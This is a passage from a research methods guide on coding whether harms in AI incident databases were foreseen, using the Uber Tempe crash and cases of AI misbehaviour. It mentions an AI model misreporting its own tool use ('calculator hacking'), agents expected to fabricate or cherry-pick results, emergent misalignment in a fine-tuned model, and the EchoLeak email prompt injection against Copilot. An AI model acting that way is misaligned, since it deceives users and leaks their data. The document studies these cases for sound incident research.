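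Coders can judge a particular decision, which they name and date in the record, instead of choosing one date for all incidents. Uber was still running tests in Tempe, so there was no release to judge. Coders could instead judge its move to a single operator in September and October 2017, or its decision to continue with single operators in March 2018. By February 2018, Uber had identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones, and had dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

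Some decisions cannot be dated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use. Coders should not use the incident date instead in such cases. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to enter the date of the harmful event where they can, so a coder who uses that date unintentionally judges foresight at the last chance to withdraw the system.

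### How narrowly to describe the harm

The same death in Tempe can receive three different codes, depending on how a coder describes it:

| Description | Code |
|---|---|
| An experimental self-driving car makes a mistake and kills someone | Foreseen and accepted |
| The software fails to react to a person crossing the road, and the only operator isn't watching | Foreseeable but missed |
| The software classifies a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, forgets her path each time, then delays braking for a second while the operator watches television | Surprise |

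If the harm is described broadly, Uber certainly foresaw it. Uber put operators in its cars because it expected the software to make mistakes, and anyone testing a two-ton vehicle on public roads knows that a mistake can kill. After the crash, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that a self-driving death "was to be expected sooner or later" (Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots*). But under this description every company that tests on public roads gets the same code, however careful it is, so coders learn nothing about Uber in particular.

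The narrow description has the opposite fault. Descriptions this detailed would make every harm count as a surprise, because nobody can predict the exact sequence of events in an accident.

The middle description is more useful because it concerns a problem Uber could have examined and dealt with. Uber trained operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber therefore relied on the operator to handle a hazard it knew about, and the NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency".

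A codebook can turn this into a rule: *describe the harm in only as much detail as someone would have needed to choose a precaution when making the decision*. That usually means stating who got hurt, how the system failed, and which existing safeguard should have prevented the harm but didn't. The safeguard matters because a company that foresees a danger and guards against it may sincerely believe it has solved the problem. Uber, for example, had foreseen that its software would fail, but it is unclear whether it foresaw that the operator would fail too.

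To apply the rule, a coder can change one detail at a time and check whether the sensible precaution changes too. A second person in the car would have been just as useful if Herzberg had been pushing a pram or the operator had been asleep, so the coder can leave out the bicycle and the television show. The coder has to keep the operator's inattention, because without that detail a manager would have thought the existing precaution was enough.

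One objection is that different precautions may call for different descriptions. After the crash, Uber changed its software to remember an object's movements even when the object's classification changes. The revised software also allowed for jaywalking, and in Uber's simulation it braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. An engineer deciding how the software should track objects would have needed a more technical description than a manager deciding how many people to put in the car.

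This is a good reason to describe the harm only after choosing the decision. For the engineer, the relevant harm is that the software loses track of where a person is heading when it reclassifies them, and nobody else stops the car. Tests with people pushing or carrying things might well have revealed the software problem. The full, narrow description makes the harm look like a surprise because it combines details from several decisions, but each problem might have been foreseeable to the person responsible for it.

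The decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking needs another description of the harm, which is that Uber's software fails to brake for someone whom Volvo's system would have detected. This harm is harder to code as missed, because Uber had limited how hard its software could brake and had designed it not to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe.

The rule is also prone to hindsight bias, because precautions are easy to think of after an accident. The codebook should count only precautions that somebody had used or proposed by the cut-off date. The second operator qualifies, although a defender of Uber could reply that the operator's job was to log events, not to watch the road. The cameras facing the operators are a clearer example, because Uber had already installed them and used them for occasional spot-checks. If no suitable precaution existed at the time, the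 coder should describe the harm in the terms a tester would have needed to plan a test for it, and many such harms will turn out to be surprises.

The AI Incident Database offers a cross-check. Atherton and McGregor define a "variant" as a separate incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If two incidents are variants, one description should normally fit both. "Similar" is vague too, but the database's editors have to apply it, and courts manage to answer a comparable question about types of harm in negligence cases.

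### How likely the harm must have seemed

A useful rule counts a harm as foreseen if the people in charge regarded it as a real possibility, serious enough to test for, guard against or argue about. Requiring them to have been practically certain of the harm would miss most cases in which they knowingly took a risk. But a standard disclaimer isn't enough to meet the threshold. If it were, a company with a long list of risks in its terms of service would be coded as having foreseen almost any harm.

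The codebook should apply this threshold to the whole planned use of the system, not to a single use. If each trip independently has a probability *p* of killing someone, the chance of at least one death in *n* trips is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. If the risk were one death per 100,000 trips, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one death over those trips would be about 39%. An engineer could honestly call the risk on any one trip negligible while expecting a substantial risk from the whole programme.

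Coders will rarely find a number like this in the evidence, but when they do, they should copy it into a note. Researchers can then separate near-certain harms from unlikely ones, as the *Model Penal Code* does, and coders don't have to guess a number when the evidence contains none.

### The decision procedure

Once these points are settled in the codebook, the coder can answer six questions in order. If the evidence on a question conflicts and neither side is clearly stronger, the answer is no.

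1. Can the coder name the party, its decision and roughly when it made that decision? If not, the code is *unclear*.
2. Is there evidence that the party aimed at the harm, or chose it as a means? If so, the code is *intended*.
3. Is there evidence that the party knew by the cut-off date that the harm was a real possibility? If so, the code is *foreseen and accepted*.
4. Is there evidence that the party did not know this? If not, the code is *unclear*.
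5. Is there evidence that reasonable care would have revealed the harm? If so, the code is *foreseeable but missed*.
6. Is there evidence that reasonable care would not have revealed it? If so, the code is *surprise*. If not, the code is *unclear*.

The fourth and sixth questions keep coders from treating a lack of evidence as proof that nobody foresaw the harm. A company that has published nothing about its testing may still have known about a problem, and a harm isn't a surprise merely because nobody has found a warning. Because of the fourth question, coders will also choose "unclear" rather than "missed" when a party intended a harm and hid all the evidence.

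The procedure gives one overall code, but the record should keep actual foresight and foreseeability in separate fields. Coders should complete the foreseeability field even when they have stopped at the fourth question. A company's private knowledge may be undiscoverable while the warnings available to it are plain, and the coder can then at least rule out a surprise. The two decisions in Tempe show the difference:

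| Field | Moving to one operator, autumn 2017 | Continuing with one operator, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual foresight | Not foreseen | Unclear |
| Confidence | Potential | None |
| Source | NTSB: Uber "did not adequately recognize" the risk of complacency | The same finding, against Uber's record of 18 phone violations |
| Foreseeability | Foreseeable | Foreseeable |
| Confidence | Known | Known |
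| Source | NTSB, on monitoring automation: "humans are very poor at this task" | The same research, and the 18 violations |
| Overall code | Foreseeable but missed | Unclear, but not a surprise |

Some evidence suggests that Uber was unaware of the danger when it made the 2017 decision. It told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the operators' work enough for one person to do both jobs, and it may have trusted its ban on phones. But "did not adequately recognize" could mean that Uber either overlooked the risk or underestimated it. Uber found the 18 violations between April 2017 and February 2018, so some may date from before the change. The confidence label is therefore only "potential".

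By March 2018 Uber knew operators were breaking the ban, so it knew its safeguard could fail. It is unclear whether anyone in charge connected this with the danger to pedestrians. They may have thought that dismissing or retraining the offenders had solved the problem.

Coders could still dispute the foreseeability entries. The NTSB does not assign fault, so its criticisms are expert opinion about safety practice, not a ruling on reasonable care. The field records whether a careful company would have seen the danger, not whether the law required it to act, so a coder would be wrong to be more lenient because neither federal nor Arizona rules required a second operator.

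### Confidence labels and quoted sources

The "known" and "potential" labels in the table come from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which AI Incident Database annotators use to record what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed the taxonomy for public reports that seldom give the technical cause, and describe it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. An annotator attaches relevant passages from the reports to a classification, then marks the classification "known" if nearly certain or "potential" if the certainty is only above average. The annotator also writes a short explanation so that others can check the reasoning.

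In one of their examples, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. Annotators take the system's goal, translation, directly from the news reports. To identify possible causes of the error, such as limited training data, they also consult similar incidents and experts' knowledge of translation models. Marking each label "known" or "potential" lets users of the data see which were established and which were inferred. In the first 41 incidents that they annotated, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential".

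The labels also make a record easier to correct. Paeth and colleagues note that editors can upgrade or downgrade a classification as they review it. If a lawsuit produced an email from an Uber manager about distracted operators, a coder could replace the "unclear" entry for March 2018 without changing the foreseeability field.

An annotator can reasonably infer a technical cause from similar incidents, because two translation systems of the same type may well fail for the same reason. But what one company knew doesn't show what another knew. Similar incidents can therefore support an entry for foreseeability, while an entry for actual foresight needs evidence about the party itself. Each entry should include a short quotation and its source. The source may be later than the cut-off date, as the NTSB's report is, provided the facts it supplies are from before that date.

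### Defaulting to "unintentional" or "unclear"

Coders will often lack the evidence to answer the fourth question. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 incidents, reports that its own data under-represent internal processes because developers and adopting organisations disclose so little. Paeth and colleagues note that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, since logs may be inadequate and people can destroy them. A codebook therefore needs a default answer for these cases, and the choice of default can affect the results more than any real difference between companies.

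Suppose a researcher codes 100 incidents and finds good evidence for only 40. Of these, 12 were intended, 8 were foreseen and accepted, 16 were foreseeable but missed, and 4 were surprises. The other 60 are doubtful.

| Code | Default to "unintentional" | Default to "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 12 | 12 |
| Unintentional (accepted, missed or surprise) | 88 | 28 |
| Unclear | 0 | 60 |

Under the first default, the researcher reports that 88% of incidents were unintentional, although the evidence supports this for only 28%. Suppose courts then release documents on 20 of the doubtful cases, and 6 of them turn out to be intended. Under the first default, intended incidents rise from 12 to 18, so malice seems to have grown by half. Under the second, the "unclear" total also falls from 60 to 40, so the change is clearly in the evidence, not in the companies' behaviour.

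Defaulting to "unintentional" gives every incident a usable code and, as in Hoffmann's scheme, avoids accusing people without proof, though "unclear" avoids that too. A better argument for the default is that it may usually be right. If only 3 of the 60 doubtful incidents were really intended, the true share of intended incidents is 15%. Defaulting to "unintentional" gives 12%, which is much closer than the 30% (12 out of 40) a researcher gets by defaulting to "unclear" and then dropping those cases from the calculation.

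Defaulting to "unclear" is therefore safer only if the doubtful cases stay in the published totals. In this example, the researcher should report that between 12% and 72% of incidents were intended. That range is wide, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower one. The researcher can still give an estimate within the range if they explain the assumption behind it.

Coders may also overuse "unclear" to avoid difficult judgements. The codebook can discourage this by requiring them to name the question where they stopped and say whether the missing evidence is undisclosed or lost. Undisclosed evidence may still come out in court, so those cases are worth coding again later.

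## Establishing what was known before the harm

Coders can rarely ask a company what it knew, so they work it out from documents. The date, author and readers of a document matter as much as its contents. An email warning of a danger doesn't show foresight if its author wrote it the day after the accident. Even if a paper describing the danger was published beforehand, coders still need evidence that somebody at the company had read it.

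### Ranking the evidence

Suppose a company releases software in June 2025 that writes up doctors' consultations. In March 2026 the software adds a drug dose that nobody mentioned, and a patient who takes it ends up in hospital. The coder is judging the decision to release, so the cut-off date is June 2025. The table ranks the evidence the coder might find, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence from before June 2025 | Did the company know? | Could it have known? |
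|---|---|---|
| An internal message about invented doses, or a test that produced them | Yes, if it reached someone who could delay the release | Yes |
| A risk assessment or system card that lists invented doses | Yes, if the entry is specific | Yes |
| A complaint from a clinic that tried an early version | Yes, if someone in charge replied or ordered a fix | Yes |
| News that a rival's transcription software had invented text | Not shown | Usually |
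| A published paper on speech software that invents text during silences | Not shown, unless the company's staff wrote or cited it | Depends on how similar the software was and how easy the paper was to find |
| A general warning that AI makes mistakes | Not shown | Barely |

Internal messages and test results are the best evidence of actual knowledge, but outsiders usually see them only through lawsuits, leaks or official inquiries, each of which favours certain documents. When an injured patient sues a company, each side's lawyers will quote the emails that most help their case. An inquiry is usually more balanced, because investigators such as those who examined the Tempe crash can read the rest of the file. A coder who has only one alarming email from a court case should look for the reply, because an answer such as "We checked, and it only happens with the old microphone" would change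 what the email proves.

The coder also has to establish that the warning reached someone with authority over the release. Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found an explicit escalation or whistleblowing channel for employees in only four. The other seven may have channels they don't publicise. But if employees had no safe way to report a danger, a lack of warnings in managers' files is poor evidence that nobody had noticed it.

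A system card is a developer's description of an AI system, its tests and its limits. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes adding a "hazard log" of potential harms that the developer identified before deployment through exercises such as red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The log would give each hazard's probability and describe the safeguards against it. A dated entry on invented doses would show that the developer had considered this harm, and the safeguards would help a coder judge whether the developer thought it had solved the problem.

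Most real documents are much less informative. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks. Of these, 52,983 had left the site's template unfilled, and 96% of all the risk sections were exact copies of others. One developer warned that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Copied text doesn't show that a particular developer thought about the harm. A developer may also have known about a harm that the card omits, because companies write public documents with customers and lawyers in mind. Coders should use an archived copy from before the cut-off date, in case the company added the warning later.

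Earlier complaints about the same system are worth searching for thoroughly, because users often notice trouble first. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A complaint on a public forum shows only that the company could have known about a problem, unless a manager's reply shows that it actually knew.

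Software has made incidents at other companies easier to find. Farsight, a tool for people designing AI applications, retrieves incident reports that resemble the prompt they are writing. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a newer tool that ranks past incidents by how closely they match a planned product's technical features, setting and users. A coder could use these tools to see what a diligent designer would have found. The coder should date each incident by when it became public rather than when it happened, because a developer in 2024 could not have learned from a rival's 2023 failure that journalists first reported in 2025.

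### Records that the press doesn't have

Coders who rely on an incident database will mostly have evidence from the lower half of the table, because journalists usually write soon after a harm comes to light, while internal documents emerge years later or never. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer primary documents, such as court filings, when starting a record, and to use the earliest source without a paywall when sources are equally good. Editors' descriptions are usually only about 500 characters long, and later documents can be added to the record as additional reports, so a coder should read all the reports and then search for court filings that nobody has added. Atherton and McGregor also warn that an institution's own account may be reliable on what it did but "self-protective about responsibility".

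*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the technical records missing from databases built on news. These include logs of what an AI agent received and did, documentation of how the system worked, and details of the tools it could use. The paper gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack but not why the assistant complied. To find out, investigators would need Copilot's logs and documentation of its defences against hidden instructions. That documentation could also be evidence of foresight, because defences built before the flaw was discovered would show that Microsoft had anticipated this type of attack.

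Most of the records on their list show why a system failed, though. To learn what people expected of the system, a coder needs records of the organisation's decisions. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving risk-assumption registers, documented safeguards, and records of how staff approved decisions or passed problems upwards. Their proposed incident report template has a field for "known limitations or safety measures", which would be very useful to a coder if it also recorded when the limitation became known and to whom. If the field doesn't require a date, a company could truthfully enter a limitation it discovered during the incident.

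To support a foresight code, an incident report would have to preserve:

- the results of all relevant tests before the decision, including those that found nothing, with dates and recipients;
- every dated version of the risk assessment, not just the latest;
- the names or roles of those who approved the decision, what they had read, and any objections;
- complaints about the system and the replies to them;
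- a log of changes to the system and its safeguards.

Conversation logs take up storage and contain private information, and companies often delete them quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. The first signs of a problem could be gone long before anyone sues. The researchers suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does risky work, such as helping people with financial decisions. Records of approvals and risk assessments are smaller and contain less about users, but they can count against a company in court. If companies expect lawyers to read their risk assessments, some will write less in them.

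### Asking experts before they see the result

Another way to learn what people could have foreseen is to ask them before they know what happened. Betley and colleagues did this for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which named what happens when training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way.

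Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's praise of Hitler and its hostility to humans. Because they didn't know which results were real, they couldn't convince themselves in hindsight that they had expected them. The survey may even have understated the surprise, since it is easier to find a result plausible when somebody else has already thought of it.

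Reasonable care can reveal a harm that no expert predicted. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, when they asked their model some ordinary questions after training. A company that did the same before release might well find it too. So a survey of experts can show that a harm was hard to predict, but a coder deciding between "missed" and "surprise" also has to ask whether it was hard to detect.

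Foreseeability also changes as research advances. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the bad training examples. The closer a prompt was to those examples, the more malicious the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across twelve combinations of model and training data. This is good evidence that the effect follows a pattern, but it doesn't show that researchers in early 2025 should have expected it, because Li and colleagues already knew that such training corrupts models and were predicting which prompts would elicit malicious answers. The paper is also from August 2026, so it isn't admissible for judging a decision made in February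 2025.

Reasonable care may come to include forecasting a model's behaviour before training it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anyone could tell from the training data alone that a model would become more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. A forecaster's score was how often it ranked a case where the problem appeared above one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. A purpose-built forecaster, which combined a language model's reading of the data with results from earlier training runs, scored 0.80. So far the method has worked on small training sets and with multiple-choice tests of behaviour, so it would be harsh to call a developer careless for not using it. That could change if the method proves reliable on the training that companies actually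 do.

Coders should also be wary of their own judgments about what experts would have known. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 researchers pairs of competing ideas and asked which had worked better in experiments. On 45 pairs from their own fields, the majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The pairs were a difficult selection, and guessing which of two methods scores higher differs from spotting a danger. Still, someone reading the published results afterwards could easily have found reasons to think the outcomes were predictable.

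For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve coauthors recorded their expectations before testing how well an AI agent could do research. Two put its chance of reaching the highest standard of success at 10% or less, and one put it at 95%. Seven expected the agent to cherry-pick results, and six expected it to make results up. Organisations could run similar surveys before their own launches, which would take little time and leave a dated record of which harms people had in mind.

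If forecasters give a range instead of a single number, a coder can measure how surprising the result was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 thought AI would probably score between 5% and 20% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The best score was 50.3%, far above that range. This forecast was about ability rather than harm, but a company could record the same kind of range for the complaints or injuries it expects.

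### How well developers anticipate harms

Comparisons of developers' warnings with later incidents suggest that developers think more about their models' mistakes than about what other people will do with the models. Rao and colleagues sorted the risks in model cards and the harms in the AI Incident Database into the same categories. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks developers mentioned but 22% of recorded incidents. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of those risks and 27% of the incidents. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks academic researchers mentioned, which is closer to its share of incidents, but they mentioned misinformation less often than developers did.

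These figures don't show that developers failed to foresee fraud. A single warning that "people may use this for scams" covers hundreds of scams, so malicious use could be a small share of warnings and a large share of incidents even if every developer had thought of it. The cards and the incidents also concern different models. Hugging Face hosts many models by small teams and hobbyists, while much of the news is about large companies' products. Allmendinger and colleagues did match incidents to the companies involved, and found that half concerned a type of risk the company had left out of its filings. But companies write those filings for investors, and may leave out risks that their engineers know well.

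The most direct test is to compare forecasts of a model's behavior with what the model then does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe such a test at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they made predictions in 20 categories, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about its use of tools, and fixed the predictions before looking at the figures from real use.

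Across several GPT-5 models, when the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it beat a simple no-change guess in only 11 of the 20 categories. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the test set-up and real use.

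Calculator hacking would be coded differently for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI was already tracking the behaviour by the time of GPT-5.4, so any resulting harm would count as foreseen, with a note that the company's estimate of the rate was far too low. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say that their method would have caught it before release. If so, the choice between "missed" and "surprise" for GPT-5.1 depends on whether anyone had used or proposed such a test by then. A coder should discount the claim slightly, because the team knew what it was looking for when it reran the test.

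The GPT-5.4 forecasts have a similar dating problem. The team finalized them before seeing the results, but after improving the method, which it did after the model's release. This is fair for testing the method, but a coder asking what OpenAI knew at release would need the original version.

Even good testing will miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A developer who tests a million conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding nothing in such a test supports a code of "surprise" only if more targeted tests would also have missed the failure, since developers can deliberately test the situations where they most fear trouble.

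### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome changes how people judge all this evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. People who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying that the British had won, and thought a reader could have given that result a probability of about 57%. When Fischhoff told other groups that one of the other outcomes had happened, their estimates for that outcome rose instead.

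Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, or as somebody who didn't know it would. Their estimates were still too high, and they didn't realise how much the result had influenced them. A coder who sincerely tries to "think back to June 2025" has the same difficulty.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) showed in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* how this affects judgements of care. One group of participants took the role of city officials deciding in advance whether to pay for a precaution against flooding, and only 24% thought the risk justified the expense. Another group saw parallel evidence at a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

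Reviewers also judge the same conduct more harshly when the outcome is more severe. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent. These reviewers were specialists judging their own field, so expertise does little to prevent this effect.

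Warning people about the bias doesn't help much either. Kamin and Rachlinski had a third group whose judge told them about the dangers of hindsight and asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. Their verdicts were not significantly different from those of the group without the warning. More specific exercises have worked better. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that people thought a scientific result less inevitable if they first had to explain how the opposite could have happened. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that thinking of two alternatives reduced the bias, while trying to think of ten increased it. People found ten so hard to produce that they apparently concluded the actual result had been likely.

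Before judging whether a harm was foreseeable, coders should write down one or two other ways the decision could have turned out. This takes a few minutes per case and will reduce hindsight bias, but not remove it. Keeping coders from knowing the outcome is more reliable.

### Coding without knowing the outcome

To keep coders from learning the outcome, one person can compile the evidence and others can code it. The compiler builds a file in which each entry gives the date the information became available, who could see it, a short quotation and its source. Sources published after the harm can supply facts from before it, but the compiler has to remove any mention of the harm. The file on the Tempe crash should include Uber's record of operators using their phones, but not the investigators' conclusions about the cause of the crash.

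The compiler knows what happened, so hindsight can still influence the choice of evidence. Somebody who searches for "invented drug doses" will find the one paper that warned of them and miss the hundred that warned of other problems. It's better to fix the search terms in advance, base them on the product instead of the harm, and include reassuring evidence as well as warnings. For the transcription software, the compiler might search for "errors in medical transcription" and copy every risk from the company's assessment, because a warning looks less decisive when it is one of two hundred. This makes the file longer, and a broad search may overlook an obscure but important document.

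The coders then receive the file with a list of possible harms, much like the researchers in the emergent misalignment survey. The list for the transcription software might include invented doses, leaked patient records and worse performance for patients with strong accents. Coders answer the questions about knowledge and reasonable care for each harm without knowing which one occurred. Listing three harms triples the number of judgements they have to make, and someone has to write alternatives detailed enough to be believable.

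Hiding the outcome from coders won't work for famous cases. Most people who study AI incidents will recognise the Tempe crash even if the compiler changes every name. Coders should say afterwards whether they recognised a case, so that the researcher can report those cases separately. It is harder to hide the outcome from language models used as coders, because their training data may include news of the incident. Wen and colleagues addressed a similar problem by testing their model only on pairs in which at least one idea came out after its training data ended. An incident researcher could do the same, but would have to exclude older incidents or leave them to human coders.

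When coders must know that a harm occurred, the compiler can still hide how severe it was. For example, the file can say that the patient took the wrong dose without saying whether the patient recovered or died. But coders need to know how serious the harm could have been, because a careful company takes more precautions with software that might kill someone. Every case file should therefore state the worst result that seemed plausible at the cut-off date, whatever happened later. Adding this takes little extra work once the file exists.

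Another problem is that every case in an incident database went wrong, so coders may read each file expecting harm. Researchers can mix in decoys, which are similar products that caused no known harm, so that coders can't safely assume harm occurred. Decoys also show how common the warning signs were. If coders find clear warnings for 70% of the incidents and 65% of the decoys, the warnings are nearly as common among the decoys and do little to explain why the incidents happened. Coders who call a harm foreseeable in a decoy aren't necessarily wrong, since many foreseeable harms never occur. Some decoys may also have caused harm that nobody reported, so the best decoys are widely used products that outsiders have examined closely.

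A researcher can measure hindsight bias by giving two groups of coders the same file and telling one group that the harm occurred and the other that it didn't. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second call the harm foreseeable, knowledge of the outcome accounts for about 15 percentage points, apart from chance differences between the groups. The second group is deceived until the study ends, so its members should agree beforehand to take part in a study that may mislead them.

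Compiling the evidence files is likely to take more time than any other step. If a file takes six hours to compile and two coders each spend half an hour on it, 100 incidents would take 600 hours of compiling and 100 hours of coding.

| Addition for 100 incidents | Extra hours |
|---|---|
| 50 decoys, with files and two coders each | 350 |
| Two more coders per incident, told that no harm occurred | 100 |
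| Two extra possible harms per incident, if each takes as long to judge as the first | 200, plus the time to write them |

A project that lacks the resources to hide the outcome from coders in every case should start with the foreseeability field, where hindsight biases coders most. Coders can usually tell whether an email from May 2025 mentions invented doses even if they know what happened in March 2026. It is much harder for them to judge fairly whether a careful company would have tested for invented doses. Even hiding the outcome in 20 randomly chosen cases, and comparing the answers with those of coders who know it, would give a rough idea of how much hindsight has affected the other 80.

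## Measuring whether coders agree

A foresight code is of little use if it depends on who read the file. To check this, researchers have two or more people code the same incidents separately and compare the answers. Good agreement shows that the codebook leads different people to the same code, but that code can still be wrong because coders can share an error such as hindsight bias. Poor agreement means that at least one coder is wrong or that the codebook permits more than one answer.

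### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of incidents to which both coders give the same code. It is easy to understand, but it makes coding look more reliable than it is when one code is much more common than the others. Two coders who label almost every incident a surprise will agree on most of them, even if neither has read the files.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

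kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate chance agreement, the researcher takes the share of incidents each coder gave a particular code, multiplies the two shares, and adds up the results for all the codes. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "foreseen" and "surprise". The table shows two possible results with the same raw agreement.

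| | Foreseen harm is rare | Foreseen harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "surprise" | 80 | 42 |
| Both coders say "foreseen" | 4 | 42 |
| Only coder A says "foreseen" | 8 | 8 |
| Only coder B says "foreseen" | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 79% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

When foreseen harm is rare, each coder uses "surprise" 88 times and "foreseen" 12 times. Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.789. Observed agreement is 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. When foreseen harm is common, each coder uses each code 50 times. Chance agreement falls to 0.5, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.68.

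### Rare categories

The low kappa can seem unfair, because the coders may be equally accurate in both cases. Suppose each coder is right about 91% of the time, whatever the incident, and they make their mistakes independently. On average, their answers would match the right-hand column if half of the incidents were really foreseen, and the left-hand column if only about 4 in 100 were. Kappa is lower in the left-hand column because the mix of incidents is different.

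But the low kappa is a useful warning. When only 4 harms in 100 were foreseen, a coder who is right 91% of the time will find nearly all of them but will also wrongly label about 9 of the 96 surprises as foreseen. Only about 30% of the incidents this coder labels as foreseen will be correct, compared with 91% when half the harms were foreseen. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but the "foreseen" code is much less trustworthy when foreseen harms are rare, and researchers often care about that code most.

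Comparing the coders' totals wouldn't reveal their disagreement. In the case where foreseen harm is rare, each coder reports 12 foreseen harms, but they agree on only 4 of the 20 incidents that either of them flagged.

Researchers should therefore publish the full table of both coders' answers, along with raw agreement, kappa and the agreement on each code. Agreement on "foreseen" is the share of "foreseen" codes that the other coder matched. That share is 8 out of 24 (33%) when foreseen harm is rare and 84 out of 100 (84%) when it is common.

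Researchers should also report how uncertain kappa is. With 100 incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.82 when foreseen harm is common, but from about −0.02 to 0.51 when it is rare, so in the rare case the coders may agree no more often than they would by chance. Double-coding extra incidents that are likely to receive a rare code gives more information about that code, but the kappa from this enriched sample will be higher than the kappa for the whole database.

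### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. Weighted kappa counts some as worse than others, which makes sense for ordered scales such as severity. The usual version squares the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9. It then divides the average disagreement by the average expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1.

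Weighted kappa is the wrong statistic for the foresight categories, even though they have a natural order, from intended through foreseen and missed to surprise. Suppose two coders agree on 26 intended harms and 26 surprises, then toss coins to decide whether each of the other 48 harms was foreseen or missed. They will agree on about 24 of those 48. Ordinary kappa is 0.68, but weighted kappa is 0.91, because it penalizes one-step disagreements lightly and all of these are one step. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which uses weighted kappa for severity, follows a common convention that treats anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect". These coders would pass that threshold without being able to tell a foreseen harm from a missed one. Weighted kappa also requires every code to have a place in the order, and "unclear" has none.

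Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

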